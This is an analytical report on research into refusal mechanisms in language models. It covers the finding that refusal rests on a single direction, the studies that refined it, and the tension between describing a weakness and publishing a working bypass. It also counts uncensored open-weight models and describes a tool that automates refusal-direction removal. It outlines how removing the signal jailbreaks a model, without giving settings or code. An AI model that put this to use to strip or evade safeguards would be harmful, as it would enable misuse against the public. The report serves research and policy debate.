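# Defensive characterisation and attack methodology in published research on jailbreak mechanisms

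## What is a refusal mechanism, and why is publishing one a problem?

A refusal mechanism is the internal computation that leads a language model to decline a request, such as one for help building a bomb. A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Over the past few years, researchers have begun to work out what happens inside a model when it declines a request and why certain techniques stop it from declining. Developers need this knowledge to repair weak safeguards, but people who want to remove the safeguards can use it too. Researchers who come to understand a refusal mechanism therefore have to decide how much to publish.

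### How a model learns to refuse

A model trained only to predict text does not consistently refuse requests, so developers train it to refuse afterwards, usually in two stages. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples. Developers make each example by giving a reasoning model a request and the relevant safety policy, and having it consult the policy and draft an answer. Another model judges the drafts, and those that break the rules are discarded. The developers then remove the policy text and train the model on the request, reasoning and answer, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Under conventional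 refusal training, the reward depends on whether the model chose correctly between complying and declining.

Yuan and colleagues argue that this all-or-nothing choice makes refusal brittle. They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained this way, two requests for identical technical information about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It refused the one whose wording suggested bad intent more strongly and answered the other in full. They propose safe-completion training, which grades the answer and gives less weight to the apparent motive. The reward is r = h × s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, each between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 0 for safety gets no reward however helpful it is, and a curt "no" gets little because it is unhelpful. The model therefore does best on a risky question by answering in general terms or by declining with an explanation and a safer suggestion.

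OpenAI built this method into GPT-5. It also compared a safe-completion model with an otherwise matched refusal-trained model on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model gave safer answers where the user's intent was unclear, and did about as well where the intent was plainly malicious. The graders judged safety by OpenAI's own policies. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that is also moving from bare refusals towards explanations and alternatives. Models still refuse outright when they cannot safely meet even part of a request, so attackers still have reason to defeat refusal.

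A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Some jailbreaks work through the wording of the request, so anyone who can prompt the model can try them. Others alter the model itself, which requires a copy of it. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. The research organisation FAR.AI, in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model and area of risk, and reports that some defences are hardened while others can be broken quickly and cheaply.

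### Looking inside a model

Behavioural testing can show that a jailbreak works. To learn why, researchers use mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations that produce a model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and sets out its vocabulary.

A model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. Two kinds of component change these numbers. Attention heads bring in information from other parts of the text, and multilayer perceptrons transform the information at each position. Every component reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. The state at any layer is therefore the word fragment's initial encoding plus everything the components have added so far, so a researcher can examine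 how much each component contributed.

Individual numbers in the list seldom have a single meaning, because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have had more success interpreting directions. The list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. A direction is a line through that space, and the strength of a concept is how far the point lies along the line. For example, on a flat map, a point 3 units east and 4 units north of the origin lies about 4.95 units along the north-east diagonal, which is a single direction that combines both coordinates.

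A circuit is a set of components or directions, plus the connections that carry information between them, that together produce a behaviour.

A direction that rises and falls with a behaviour is correlated with it but may not cause it. To test for causation, researchers change the internal signal and observe whether the behaviour changes too. Barez and colleagues include this causal requirement in their definition of a feature, the internal counterpart of a concept. A feature's activity must both predict the concept and affect what the model does.

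### One direction, and what later work added

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal depended largely on one direction in each of 13 open chat models, which had from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing that direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The team also examined one jailbreak in one small model and found that it pulled the attention of key components away from the harmful part of the request. Activation along the refusal direction then fell to about the level that harmless requests produce.

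The authors presented the work as an existence proof. They warned that it might not extend to larger or proprietary models, and that nobody knew exactly what the direction represented. It could as easily be "harm" or "danger" as refusal. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that can steer a model towards or away from refusal need not be the only internal structure that does so, or capture everything about how the model represents refusal.

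Later experiments support this caution. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of directions, called "concept cones", in which every direction controls refusal. The cones had up to five dimensions in all the models tested. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, separated the signal for judging a request harmful from the signal for refusing it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal but leave the judgement of harm in place. This is useful to defenders because a monitor that reads the judgement might catch an attack that has suppressed the refusal.

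In *Refusal Steering* (December 2025), García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus studied political refusal in Qwen models, a Chinese open-weight family, and claimed that refusal information is spread over many dimensions rather than concentrated in a single direction. They computed one direction and found that its ten largest coordinates held only 1.9 percent of its total magnitude. This direct evidence is weak because a single direction can draw on thousands of coordinates, just as a diagonal on a map draws on both of the map's coordinates.

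Another result in the same paper is stronger evidence against a single all-purpose refusal signal. In an 80-billion-parameter model, the researchers cut refusals on politically sensitive questions from 92 to 24 percent, while the model still refused 99 of 100 harmful requests. In two 4-billion-parameter models, refusals of the same harmful requests fell to 78 and 55 percent. The researchers suspect that a larger model has more room to keep different kinds of refusal separate. Size may not be the only factor, because other ways of computing the direction lowered the 80-billion-parameter model's safety refusals by 7 to 18 points.

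In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also examined whether different grounds for refusing have different mechanisms. They compared the directions for eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance, including safety refusals, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions differed a good deal. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and mostly the style of the refusal varied. Removing a direction had less uniform effects. When the team removed the safety direction, the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the time in the categories unrelated to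 safety.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (September 2026) studied two of these grounds under tighter control. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set contains an unanswerable request about something that does not exist, an improper request about something real and sensitive, and a harmless counterpart to each with nearly the same wording. The directions for refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety overlapped, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest, so calling them separate would overstate the finding. A smaller part specific to each type appeared mainly in the last layers. The researchers describe a two-stage process in which the refusal is determined first and its grounds second.

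Both teams tested Google's Gemma 2 9B. Son and colleagues measured a similarity of about 0.71 in it, above the typical range that Joad and colleagues report. Some of the gap probably comes from study design, because Joad and colleagues drew their categories from four datasets with different subject matter, and a difference in topic can be mistaken for a difference in refusal.

The theory has grown more complicated, but in the open models researchers have tested, a simple intervention still increases or decreases refusal, as the 2024 result showed. An attacker can use this intervention without knowing which account of the geometry is right.

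### Who can use the finding, and who can fix the flaw

All of these experiments required direct access to the model's weights, or parameters, which are the learned numbers that determine its computations. Open-weight and closed models differ in who has that access. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines a closed model as one that people reach only through its developer's own interface. The developer can therefore change the model, limit access to it, take it offline and monitor how people use it. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can download, run, adapt and pass on, and that nobody can recall.

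For a closed model, a mechanistic finding is directly useful mainly to the developer, who can check whether the weakness exists and retrain the model or add outside filters. Outsiders cannot reach the internal signal. They could try a jailbreak developed on an open model, but Arditi and colleagues considered the evidence that such jailbreaks transfer to closed models unclear.

Anyone who can reproduce the experiment on an open-weight model can also keep and share the result, a copy that no longer refuses, known as an uncensored model. The developer can strengthen the next release but cannot change the copies already in circulation. A user who runs a model privately can also leave out any external filter the developer recommends. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, summarising an international scientific assessment from February 2026, notes that misuse is harder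 to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

How much this matters depends on what open models can do. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In 2024, Arditi and colleagues could reasonably describe the consequences of a successful attack on a chat assistant as modest. Because the lag is only months, that judgement needs to be reassessed for each generation of models.

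### Putting a number on a bypass

Papers on jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which a bypass gets the harmful answer. If a tester submits 100 harmful requests and gets harmful answers to 40, the rate is 40 percent.

The figure depends heavily on how many attempts the tester counts. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards around half the time when they have ten attempts. If attempts were independent, a technique that worked 7 percent of the time on a single attempt would reach about that level over ten. The figure also depends on test conditions. For the same altered model, Arditi and colleagues report 22.6 percent under one configuration and 79.9 percent under another.

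Success is also hard to measure. A program that searches for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" will count nonsense as a success, so Arditi and colleagues added a separate classifier to judge whether the answer was harmful. The models studied by García-Ferrero and colleagues often avoided political questions by reciting an official line, which such a program would miss because it contains no refusal phrase.

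### The decision at the point of writing up

Dual use means that the same knowledge can be used to protect and to harm. An explanation of how car thieves work, for example, can help an owner choose a lock or a thief choose a method. OpenAI's revised policy, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, lets a model give only a broad overview of commonly known methods. Knowledge of where a refusal mechanism is located is also dual-use, but no policy writer has decided in advance how much of it researchers should publish.

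Researchers can show that a signal is sufficient for refusal by strengthening it and watching the model decline harmless requests, which endangers nobody. But to show that the signal is necessary, they have to remove it and watch the model comply with harmful requests. This second experiment persuades other scientists that the mechanism is real, but it is also a working jailbreak. Leaving it out of the paper gives readers less reason to believe the claim and developers less information to use, while describing it in full, with code, gives readers who want an uncensored model what they need.

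The team has many smaller choices between those two courses: how precisely to describe the mechanism's location, which success rates to print, whether to share the code or the altered model, and whether to warn the developer first. Other teams' practice offers only partial guidance. Arditi and colleagues released their method and code, judging that this changed the risk very little, while Son and colleagues published their analysis with a short request that readers use it responsibly. A team can later release anything it holds back, but once it has published a working method against an open-weight model, it can withdraw neither the method nor the model.

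## Where does describing a weakness end and supplying an attack begin?

A team that learns how a model refuses can publish the finding in more or less detail. Defensive characterisation measures and explains a weakness in a way that helps people detect it, repair it or judge the risk, without supplying a working way to exploit it. An attack methodology describes the bypass completely enough for a competent reader to carry it out. Most papers on refusal fall between the two, and their position depends on what they include and what their readers already know.

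### A scale of detail

The table lists six levels of detail, ordered from least to most useful to an attacker. The ordering is this report's own, not a published standard.

| What the team publishes | What a reader learns | What an attacker still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that a weakness exists | Someone has found a way past refusal | Everything |
| A read-only measurement of an internal signal | Which signal tracks refusal, and how closely | Proof that the signal matters, and a way to change it |
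| A test that strengthens refusal | The signal can cause refusal | The reverse intervention |
| A test that weakens refusal | Suppressing the signal stops refusal | Settings and working code |
| Settings and code | How to repeat the bypass | The model and a computer that can run it |
| Altered weights | Nothing more about the mechanism | A computer that can run the model |

The steps differ in what they add. Going from publishing code to publishing altered weights adds no knowledge, but it lets anyone who can download a file use the result, not only programmers.

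Omitting steps from a paper leaves smaller gaps as public knowledge grows. Since the single-direction study of 2024, specialists have been able to fill in the missing steps themselves. For them, a precise measurement on a named open-weight model may come close to an attack methodology. Readers who can't program get nothing usable until someone releases the altered weights.

Even a read-only measurement carries some risk. Barez and colleagues point out that if a developer monitors a model through publicly known internal features, attackers may construct inputs that don't activate those features. The measurement then helps an attacker evade a detector, although it doesn't show how to remove refusal.

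### Reading a signal without changing it

A read-only measurement is taken during an ordinary run and does not change the model's behaviour. For example, cosine similarity measures how closely a single activation aligns with a direction.

Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and a harmful request produces the activation (4, 3).

1. Multiply the matching coordinates and add the results: 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8.
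2. Find the length of the activation: √(4² + 3²) = 5.
3. Divide the sum by the two lengths multiplied together: 4.8 ÷ (5 × 1) = 0.96.

The activation points almost exactly along the refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a harmless request produces the activation (4, −3), which also has length 5. Its dot product with the refusal direction is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, so the similarity is 0. A developer could build a simple monitor that flags any request scoring above, say, 0.5.

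In Qwen2.5-7B, Son and colleagues found a similarity of 0.983 between the activations for requests the model refused for lack of knowledge and those for requests it refused for safety. This is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because the harmless counterparts of the same requests scored 0.988. Something all these prompts share, such as their wording, could produce figures that high. The researchers learned more from how each refused request differed from its harmless counterpart.

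They also trained simple classifiers to recognise refusal from the activations alone. A classifier trained on safety refusals recognised refusals from ignorance with 80 to 86 percent accuracy. One trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50. These results are useful to anyone building a monitor because they show which training examples carry over to the other kind of refusal. The researchers obtained them without making the model answer any harmful requests.

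### Why the strongest evidence looks like an attack

The difficulty of publishing evidence that a signal is necessary for refusal rests on three premises:

1. A signal that rises and falls with refusal may not cause it.
2. Showing that a component is necessary for refusal means removing or suppressing it.
3. A model that no longer refuses is what an attacker wants.

It follows that the strongest evidence for a refusal mechanism is itself a bypass.

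The premise about correlation is sound, since a signal might track alarming vocabulary and have no influence on what the model does next. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) present a method in *CircuitSteer* for changing a model's behaviour at several layers at once. They choose internal features partly by whether the features are active together, and acknowledge that this only approximates causal influence. Their causal evidence comes from experiments in which they disabled or replaced parts of the method.

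But defenders don't always need to know the cause. A monitor can work on correlation alone, provided the correlation holds when attackers try to break it. The argument therefore applies to claims about how refusal works, and many useful defensive findings are not claims of this kind.

An attacker wants a useful harmful answer, and a model that stops refusing may not give one, for instance because it has also lost much of its ability. A fall in the refusal rate is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a rise in useful harmful answers.

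The conclusion also doesn't establish that the team has to publish a bypass, only that it has to carry one out. Publication would be necessary if readers would believe only results they could repeat. A team could instead report how far refusals fell, leave out the settings, and let a reviewer or the developer repeat the test in private. Other readers would have to take the result on trust, but the causal evidence would still exist.

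### Two designs from autumn 2026

Two recent studies handle the premise about removal in opposite ways. In September, Son and colleagues took harmless requests that their models normally answer, strengthened the refusal directions and counted how often the models refused. Refusals generally rose, strongly in Llama, moderately in Qwen and only a little in Gemma. They repeated the test with random directions to check that refusal wasn't just a response to any disturbance.

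This design can show that a direction can push a model towards refusal. When the researchers strengthened the part specific to ignorance, the model tended to explain its refusal by citing a lack of information, and strengthening the part specific to safety brought out safety reasons. The design can't show that the model relies on either direction when it refuses a harmful request without intervention.

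Son and colleagues removed attention heads and measured the effect on the internal signal, not on the model's answers. Removing the heads most closely associated with the shared refusal direction weakened the signal more than removing random heads did. They say that this doesn't establish a complete causal circuit. Neither test required the model to give a harmful answer.

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) investigated which components assemble the refusal signal in four open-weight models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. They suppressed the signal in selected components and used attack success rate to decide which ones mattered, with a separate model judging whether each answer was harmful. Suppressing the signal in 28 to 48 percent of the components they considered achieved 88 to 101 percent of the standard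 method's attack success.

They then suppressed the signal only in the components they had left out. In Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4-Mini, this produced almost no harmful answers, with attack success of 1.6 and 3.3 percent. In Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-4B, attack success was 17.8 and 34.6 percent, so the excluded components also carry part of the signal in those models. The team suggests that these two models encode refusal more redundantly, and leaves open whether architecture, training or size explains it.

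This design links an internal signal to whether a model gives harmful answers to harmful requests, which is the behaviour that matters. Siu and colleagues claim that their sets of components are sufficient to reproduce the bypass, but not that they are the smallest such sets. They also studied one direction per model, so they can't say that they have mapped everything involved in refusal.

Siu and colleagues provide the stronger evidence, but their publication is also more usable for an attack. They released all their code and raw results, which puts the work at the "settings and code" level of the scale. The September study supports a narrower claim, and a reader who wanted a bypass would have to add the experiment it left out.

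### Can another experiment replace removal?

Adding a signal is the most obvious substitute for removing it. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) ran both tests on the same three models in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, which gives an unusually direct way to judge this substitute. They strengthened a vector to make the models refuse harmless requests, and reversed the same vector to make them answer harmful ones. They then blocked different routes through the models and recorded how much of each effect disappeared.

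When the researchers stopped the vector from influencing which parts of the text the attention heads drew on, the added refusals fell by only 3 to 11 percentage points and the bypass by only 6 to 15. Both tests showed that this part of attention matters little, so a team that had only strengthened refusal would have reached the same conclusion on this question.

The tests gave conflicting results on another question. The researchers separately blocked the vector's direct path into the information that attention heads pass on and its direct path into the multilayer perceptrons. The table gives the percentage points lost in each case.

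| Model | Added refusals: attention path blocked | Added refusals: perceptron path blocked | Bypass: attention path blocked | Bypass: perceptron path blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35 | 29 | 60 | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86 | 50 | 38 | 76 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 17 | 60 | 46 | 33 |

In Gemma, the attention path mattered more in both tests. In Llama and Qwen, the more important path differed between the tests. Judging only by the test that strengthened refusal, the attention path would seem more important in Llama, but the perceptron path contributed more to the bypass. The figures come from 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, so small differences deserve little weight, but most of these gaps are large. Adding a signal can show that it influences refusal, but it is an unreliable guide to which components a safeguard depends on.

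The safety advantage is also smaller than it looks, because both tests use the same vector. A team that publishes full settings for the strengthening test has also published most of what a specialist needs for the weakening one. The main benefit is that the paper contains no harmful answers and no demonstration that the bypass works.

Harmless requests that models wrongly refuse are a closer substitute. A researcher can suppress the signal and see whether the model now answers a question it should have answered, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program. That tests whether the signal is necessary for those refusals, and every answer is safe to print. Such refusals are common. When Son and colleagues ran a standard set of safe but suspicious-sounding requests, the unmodified Llama model refused 26 percent, Qwen 35 percent and Gemma 83 percent.

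The weakness of this substitute is that training can reduce mistaken refusals while preserving justified ones, so a mechanism behind the mistaken refusals may not be the whole mechanism behind the justified ones. When the same researchers retrained the three models for other purposes, refusals of safe requests fell to 15, 18 and 32 percent. The models still refused nearly all the unsafe requests in the same test, and Gemma refused more of them than before. The intervention is also the same for both kinds of refusal, so an attacker with the code only has to change the requests.

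Researchers could instead work on small or old models whose harmful answers would be of little use to anyone. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) show what such work can achieve, and its limits, in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, mainly on a harmless grammatical task in which the model should complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with "Mary". They traced circuits from a single ordinary run of the model, and found that removing some of the signals they had identified often measurably affected its performance on the task.

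The circuits varied a great deal. In GPT-2 they depended heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia they changed with smaller differences in wording. Across several languages, the same components often took part but carried different signals. If the circuit for completing a simple sentence differs between two small models, the location of refusal in an old model is poor evidence of its location in a current one. Some small models don't refuse reliably enough to study. Saadatinia and colleagues left Gemma 2 2B out of their refusal test because they were using the base version, which has had no refusal training.

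In the 2024 study, the same intervention worked on both small and large models. A demonstration on a small model can therefore give attackers the technique they want without showing where the mechanism is located in a current system, which is the detail scientists most want. Small models are more useful for checking whether a measuring tool works before researchers apply it, read-only, to a current model.

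The remaining option is to remove a component and report only the internal effect, as Son and colleagues did. Siu and colleagues also used an internal measure, to screen out clearly redundant components. They preferred it at that stage because it changes smoothly and incoherent answers can inflate attack success. For the final selection they relied on behaviour, and one of their results shows why. In Qwen3-4B, leaving out either of two components lowered attack success by about 10 percentage points, even though both appeared to push against the refusal direction, which might suggest that they contribute nothing to the bypass.

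None of these substitutes can establish that a current model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a particular component. They can support narrower claims, which are enough for many papers. A developer deciding what to repair may well need the stronger claim, but can run the removal test without publishing it.

### Does stated intent change what a reader can do?

Researchers who publish a removal test often explain their reasons in an ethics statement. Saadatinia and colleagues write that they include their refusal results "to characterize alignment fragility, not to enable misuse". *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes its purpose as understanding failures of safety training, and strongly discourages using the findings to weaken deployed systems.

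There is no reason to doubt the researchers' sincerity, but their intent does not change what readers can do with a published method. Intent matters only where it changes what the paper contains, for example by leading a team to drop an experiment or withhold a setting. The other reasons in an ethics statement therefore deserve more attention than the declaration of purpose.

Saadatinia and colleagues point out that they used an existing public set of harmful requests and introduced no new attack prompts. This is true but offers limited protection, because their intervention acts on the model's internals and doesn't depend on clever wording. They also argue that the method is much less accessible than jailbreaking by prompt, since it requires specialised tools and analysis. However, the tools are already public and the team has released code for the method, so running it may take much less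 expertise than inventing it did. The team reports that the analysis took about 38 seconds on one graphics processor for the smaller of its two main models.

Their better argument is that earlier work had already shown refusal to be fragile. This is a claim about marginal uplift, meaning what a publication lets an attacker do beyond what public methods already allowed. In the refusal experiment, a Llama model's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests fell from 89 percent to zero, but the researchers counted refusals by searching for keywords and report no separate check of whether the answers were harmful or useful. The text also became less natural, with the median on the standard statistical measure rising from 13.4 to 35.7.

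The refusal experiment is in an appendix, and the tests that show why the method works are about toxic language and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The team could have left out refusal and kept its central argument, but its claim about what the method can do would have been narrower.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the risk more directly, conceding that their analysis "may provide a path to jailbreaking LLMs more effectively", but they argue that the benefits outweigh the harms. They say attackers can already jailbreak models with prompts, whereas this method requires access to the weights. But attackers already have that access to open-weight models, the kind the team studied. They also argue that understanding the bypass can motivate stronger defences, which is plausible, but they don't test a defence.

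Siu and colleagues go further and acknowledge that work on jailbreaking "directly enables misuse". They argue in their defence that their bypass is generally weaker than earlier ones, and that the one exception improves on them by about one percent. This is a better kind of argument than an appeal to intent, because readers can check it against the results.

It relies on attack success alone, though, and another of their measurements supports the opposite conclusion. In Phi-4-Mini, suppressing the signal in every component they considered lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 22 percentage points, compared with 2 when they suppressed it only in the components they had identified. An attacker would want a model that stops refusing but keeps its abilities, so in this model the more precise account of the mechanism also led to a better attack. In the other three models, the two interventions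 differed by less than one point on the same test.

Sometimes a paper contains more than its ethics statement suggests. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) responds to the risk of misuse in its ethics statement by focusing on "aggregate scientific findings". Its reproducibility statement lists intervention protocols, evaluation prompts and results for each configuration among the material provided, and says that this material contains the details needed to reproduce the analyses. Other scientists have good reason to want this material, but it goes well beyond aggregate findings.

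Barez and colleagues advise researchers to weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and to withhold them when the harm warrants it. They also reject dual use as a reason to restrict interpretability research itself. These positions are compatible because a team can study a mechanism fully and still decide, item by item, which measurements, settings and files a reader needs to judge the claim.

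## Why did the authors of the 2024 refusal study publish, and were they right?

The single-direction study of 2024 is a good test case for these choices because Arditi and colleagues explained why they published, and their reasons can now be checked against more than two years of evidence.

### What the team released

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) published their work in two steps. On 27 April 2024, they posted a preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, on a forum for AI alignment research. It explained the method, linked to a demonstration that anyone could run online, and included excerpts from harmful answers. The full paper followed on 17 June, with results for all 13 models and a link to the code. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, included it in that year's programme.

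The method and a working demonstration had been public for seven weeks when the paper appeared in June, so withholding the code then would have achieved little. The more important decision was to publish the preview post in April. In that post, the team wrote that the method introduced no new risk, because people already knew that fine-tuning could remove safeguards cheaply. In the paper, they were more careful and conceded that the method made removing safeguards slightly easier.

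### The argument for publishing

The "Ethical considerations" section of the paper makes a short argument with four premises:

1. Anyone who has an open-weight model can already remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it.
2. The new method is simpler and costs less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model, but it lowers the barrier only marginally.
3. The models of 2024 pose a fairly low risk of misuse, although rapid progress could soon make the risk significant.
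4. Public evidence that safeguards are fragile helps people make better decisions about policy and research, including whether to release more powerful models openly.

The team concluded that publishing would not substantially change the risk of releasing models openly, and that the evidence was worth having.

The premises about fine-tuning and fragility are in tension. If fine-tuning had already shown that safeguards can be removed cheaply, the paper added about as little evidence of fragility as it added risk. Its new contribution was the explanation of how refusal works. The team also gave this as a reason in the preview post, writing that the bypass validated their account of the model's internals. The case for publishing therefore depends more on scientific value, and on the defences others could build from the finding, than the ethics section suggests.

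### Could people already remove safeguards?

The premise about fine-tuning was correct. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reviews earlier work in which one team used 2024 technology to strip most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Another team used 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request it had previously refused. The refusal study's method saved up to $195 on the cost of modifying the 70-billion-parameter model, which would matter little to anyone seriously planning to misuse it.

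Fine-tuning also works about as well as the refusal-direction method. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 uncensored models from each of the main production methods on 55 harmful prompts. The fine-tuned models answered 78 percent without refusing, compared with 21 percent for their original models. For the refusal-direction method, the figures were 68 and 13 percent. The two methods therefore raised compliance by almost the same amount, 57 and 56 percentage points. The samples are small, and the researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases, but harmfulness scores from two other language models also showed little difference between the methods.

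In the preview post, the team added that developers had already released a base version of every model in the study, without safety training. Criminals had used such models. According to Lin and colleagues, GPT-J-6B, one of the earliest models without safeguards on the platform Hugging Face, reportedly powered WormGPT, a chatbot advertised on criminal forums by its sellers. But a base model mainly continues text, whereas a chat model also follows instructions. A chat model that no longer refuses therefore gives more help to someone with little skill, which makes the availability of base models a weaker defence of publication than the availability of fine-tuning.

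The claim that the method lowered the barrier only "marginally" is harder to assess. It is fair about the dollar cost for someone who could already fine-tune a model. But the number of people able to make an uncensored model could have grown more than marginally, because programmers can automate a simple method and share the tool with people who don't know how to fine-tune. Testing this requires data on how many such models exist and how people made them.

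### Two counts of uncensored models

Most of these models are on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload or download a model. Lin and colleagues published a count in August 2025. They collected 17,104 candidates by searching for popular model names and words such as "uncensored", and by consulting directories and applications. They then mapped which models and datasets were derived from which others. A program trained on 2,436 labelled models used these links and each model's description to predict whether the rest had safeguards. It classed 11,598 as uncensored. The researchers tested 84 of these and considered all of them uncensored.

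In September 2026, the security company 10a Labs published a second count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and examined everything that 15 prolific producers had uploaded. This yielded 17,727 repositories, the folders in which the site stores models and datasets. GPT-5 classified 12,360 of them as connected with removing safeguards. Nobody checked its classifications against human judgement.

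| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Total | 11,598 models | 12,360 repositories |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Merged models | 744 | 547 |
| Models made by removing safeguards | 1,620 by training or fine-tuning, 548 by the refusal-direction method | 3,471 originals, all methods together |
| Datasets | Counted separately | 178 |

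A compressed copy stores the same model with less precise numbers so that it runs on an ordinary computer. Such copies make up about two-thirds of the later total and three-quarters of the earlier one. Both headline figures therefore mostly count repackaged copies of uncensored models rather than new models. The categories in the 2025 study also overlap slightly, and its researchers could not determine how developers made about 2 percent of the models.

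The two totals depend heavily on search terms and definitions, so subtracting one from the other does not show that people added only 762 models in eight months. 10a Labs alone found roughly 1,500 new originals in the last four and a half months of its period. The later study omits everything before 2024, while the earlier one includes base models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, its most downloaded entry with almost 20 million downloads. The later study also has fewer compressed copies, although it runs to a later date.

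Lin and colleagues also report that the number of new uncensored models grew from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025, but they don't say in the text what period each figure covers. The figures appear to be monthly, because a steady rise would average 457 models a month, or about 11,000 over 24 months, which is close to their total of 11,598. Quarterly figures would give about 3,700 models and weekly figures about 47,500.

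### Did the paper cause the growth?

The growth that Lin and colleagues describe began in April 2023, a year before the preview post, so the study cannot have started that growth, though it might have accelerated it. In a third count, covering 8,608 repositories up to September 2025, Sokhansanj found the strongest growth in the second half of 2024, just after the paper appeared.

That timing is suggestive, but the same data point to another cause. The number of uncensored models tended to jump after popular new open-weight models came out, and growth appeared to slow when there were fewer notable releases. The count also relied on keywords, including "roleplay", which can match models that nobody altered to remove safeguards. The journal published a two-page annotation to the article by Sokhansanj (2026), which is worth reading alongside it before relying on the exact figures.

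The share of models made by each method is more informative. Lin and colleagues attributed 2,168 models either to the refusal-direction method or to training and fine-tuning. By July 2025, about a year after the paper, the refusal-direction method accounted for a quarter of them. Its share of newly made models was higher, because the other group includes models made before the method existed, but fine-tuning remained important.

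WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. NCITE found that by 2026 models made with this method outnumbered those made by other methods. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 of them, up from about 600 in 2024. That count may include compressed copies, so it is not directly comparable with the 548 models in the 2025 study.

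A larger share still does not show how many models exist because of the paper, since some people who used the method would otherwise have fine-tuned a model. If people would have made a proportion s of the models anyway, the method added only the remaining 1 − s. For the 548 models found by July 2025, an s of 0.8 would mean the method added about 110 models, or 1 percent of that study's total. For the 6,000 models listed in 2026, an s of 0.5 would mean it added 3,000. These values of s are only illustrations, and the real values cannot be worked out from any of the three counts.

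### The break came with a tool

The clearest change in the trend came about 17 months after the paper. In late 2025, a programmer released a free tool that automates the method, so users no longer have to understand a model's internals. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. Producers had published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months, and they published about 338 a month over the next four and a half.

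The tool may not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54 percent of new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout the later period, about 155 originals a month showed no sign of the tool, well above the earlier average of 89. Production may already have been rising for other reasons. But 21 percent of all originals carried no information about technique, and some of those may also have been made with the tool.

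The number of producers is better evidence that the tool brought in new people. 10a Labs counted roughly 640 producers before the tool's release and more than 1,055 by March 2026. The rate of new producers rose from about 29 a month to about 92. People who used the tool made 4.6 models each on average, compared with 2.1 for people who used one common type of fine-tuning, and were less likely to stop after one. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do work that once required a senior data scientist.

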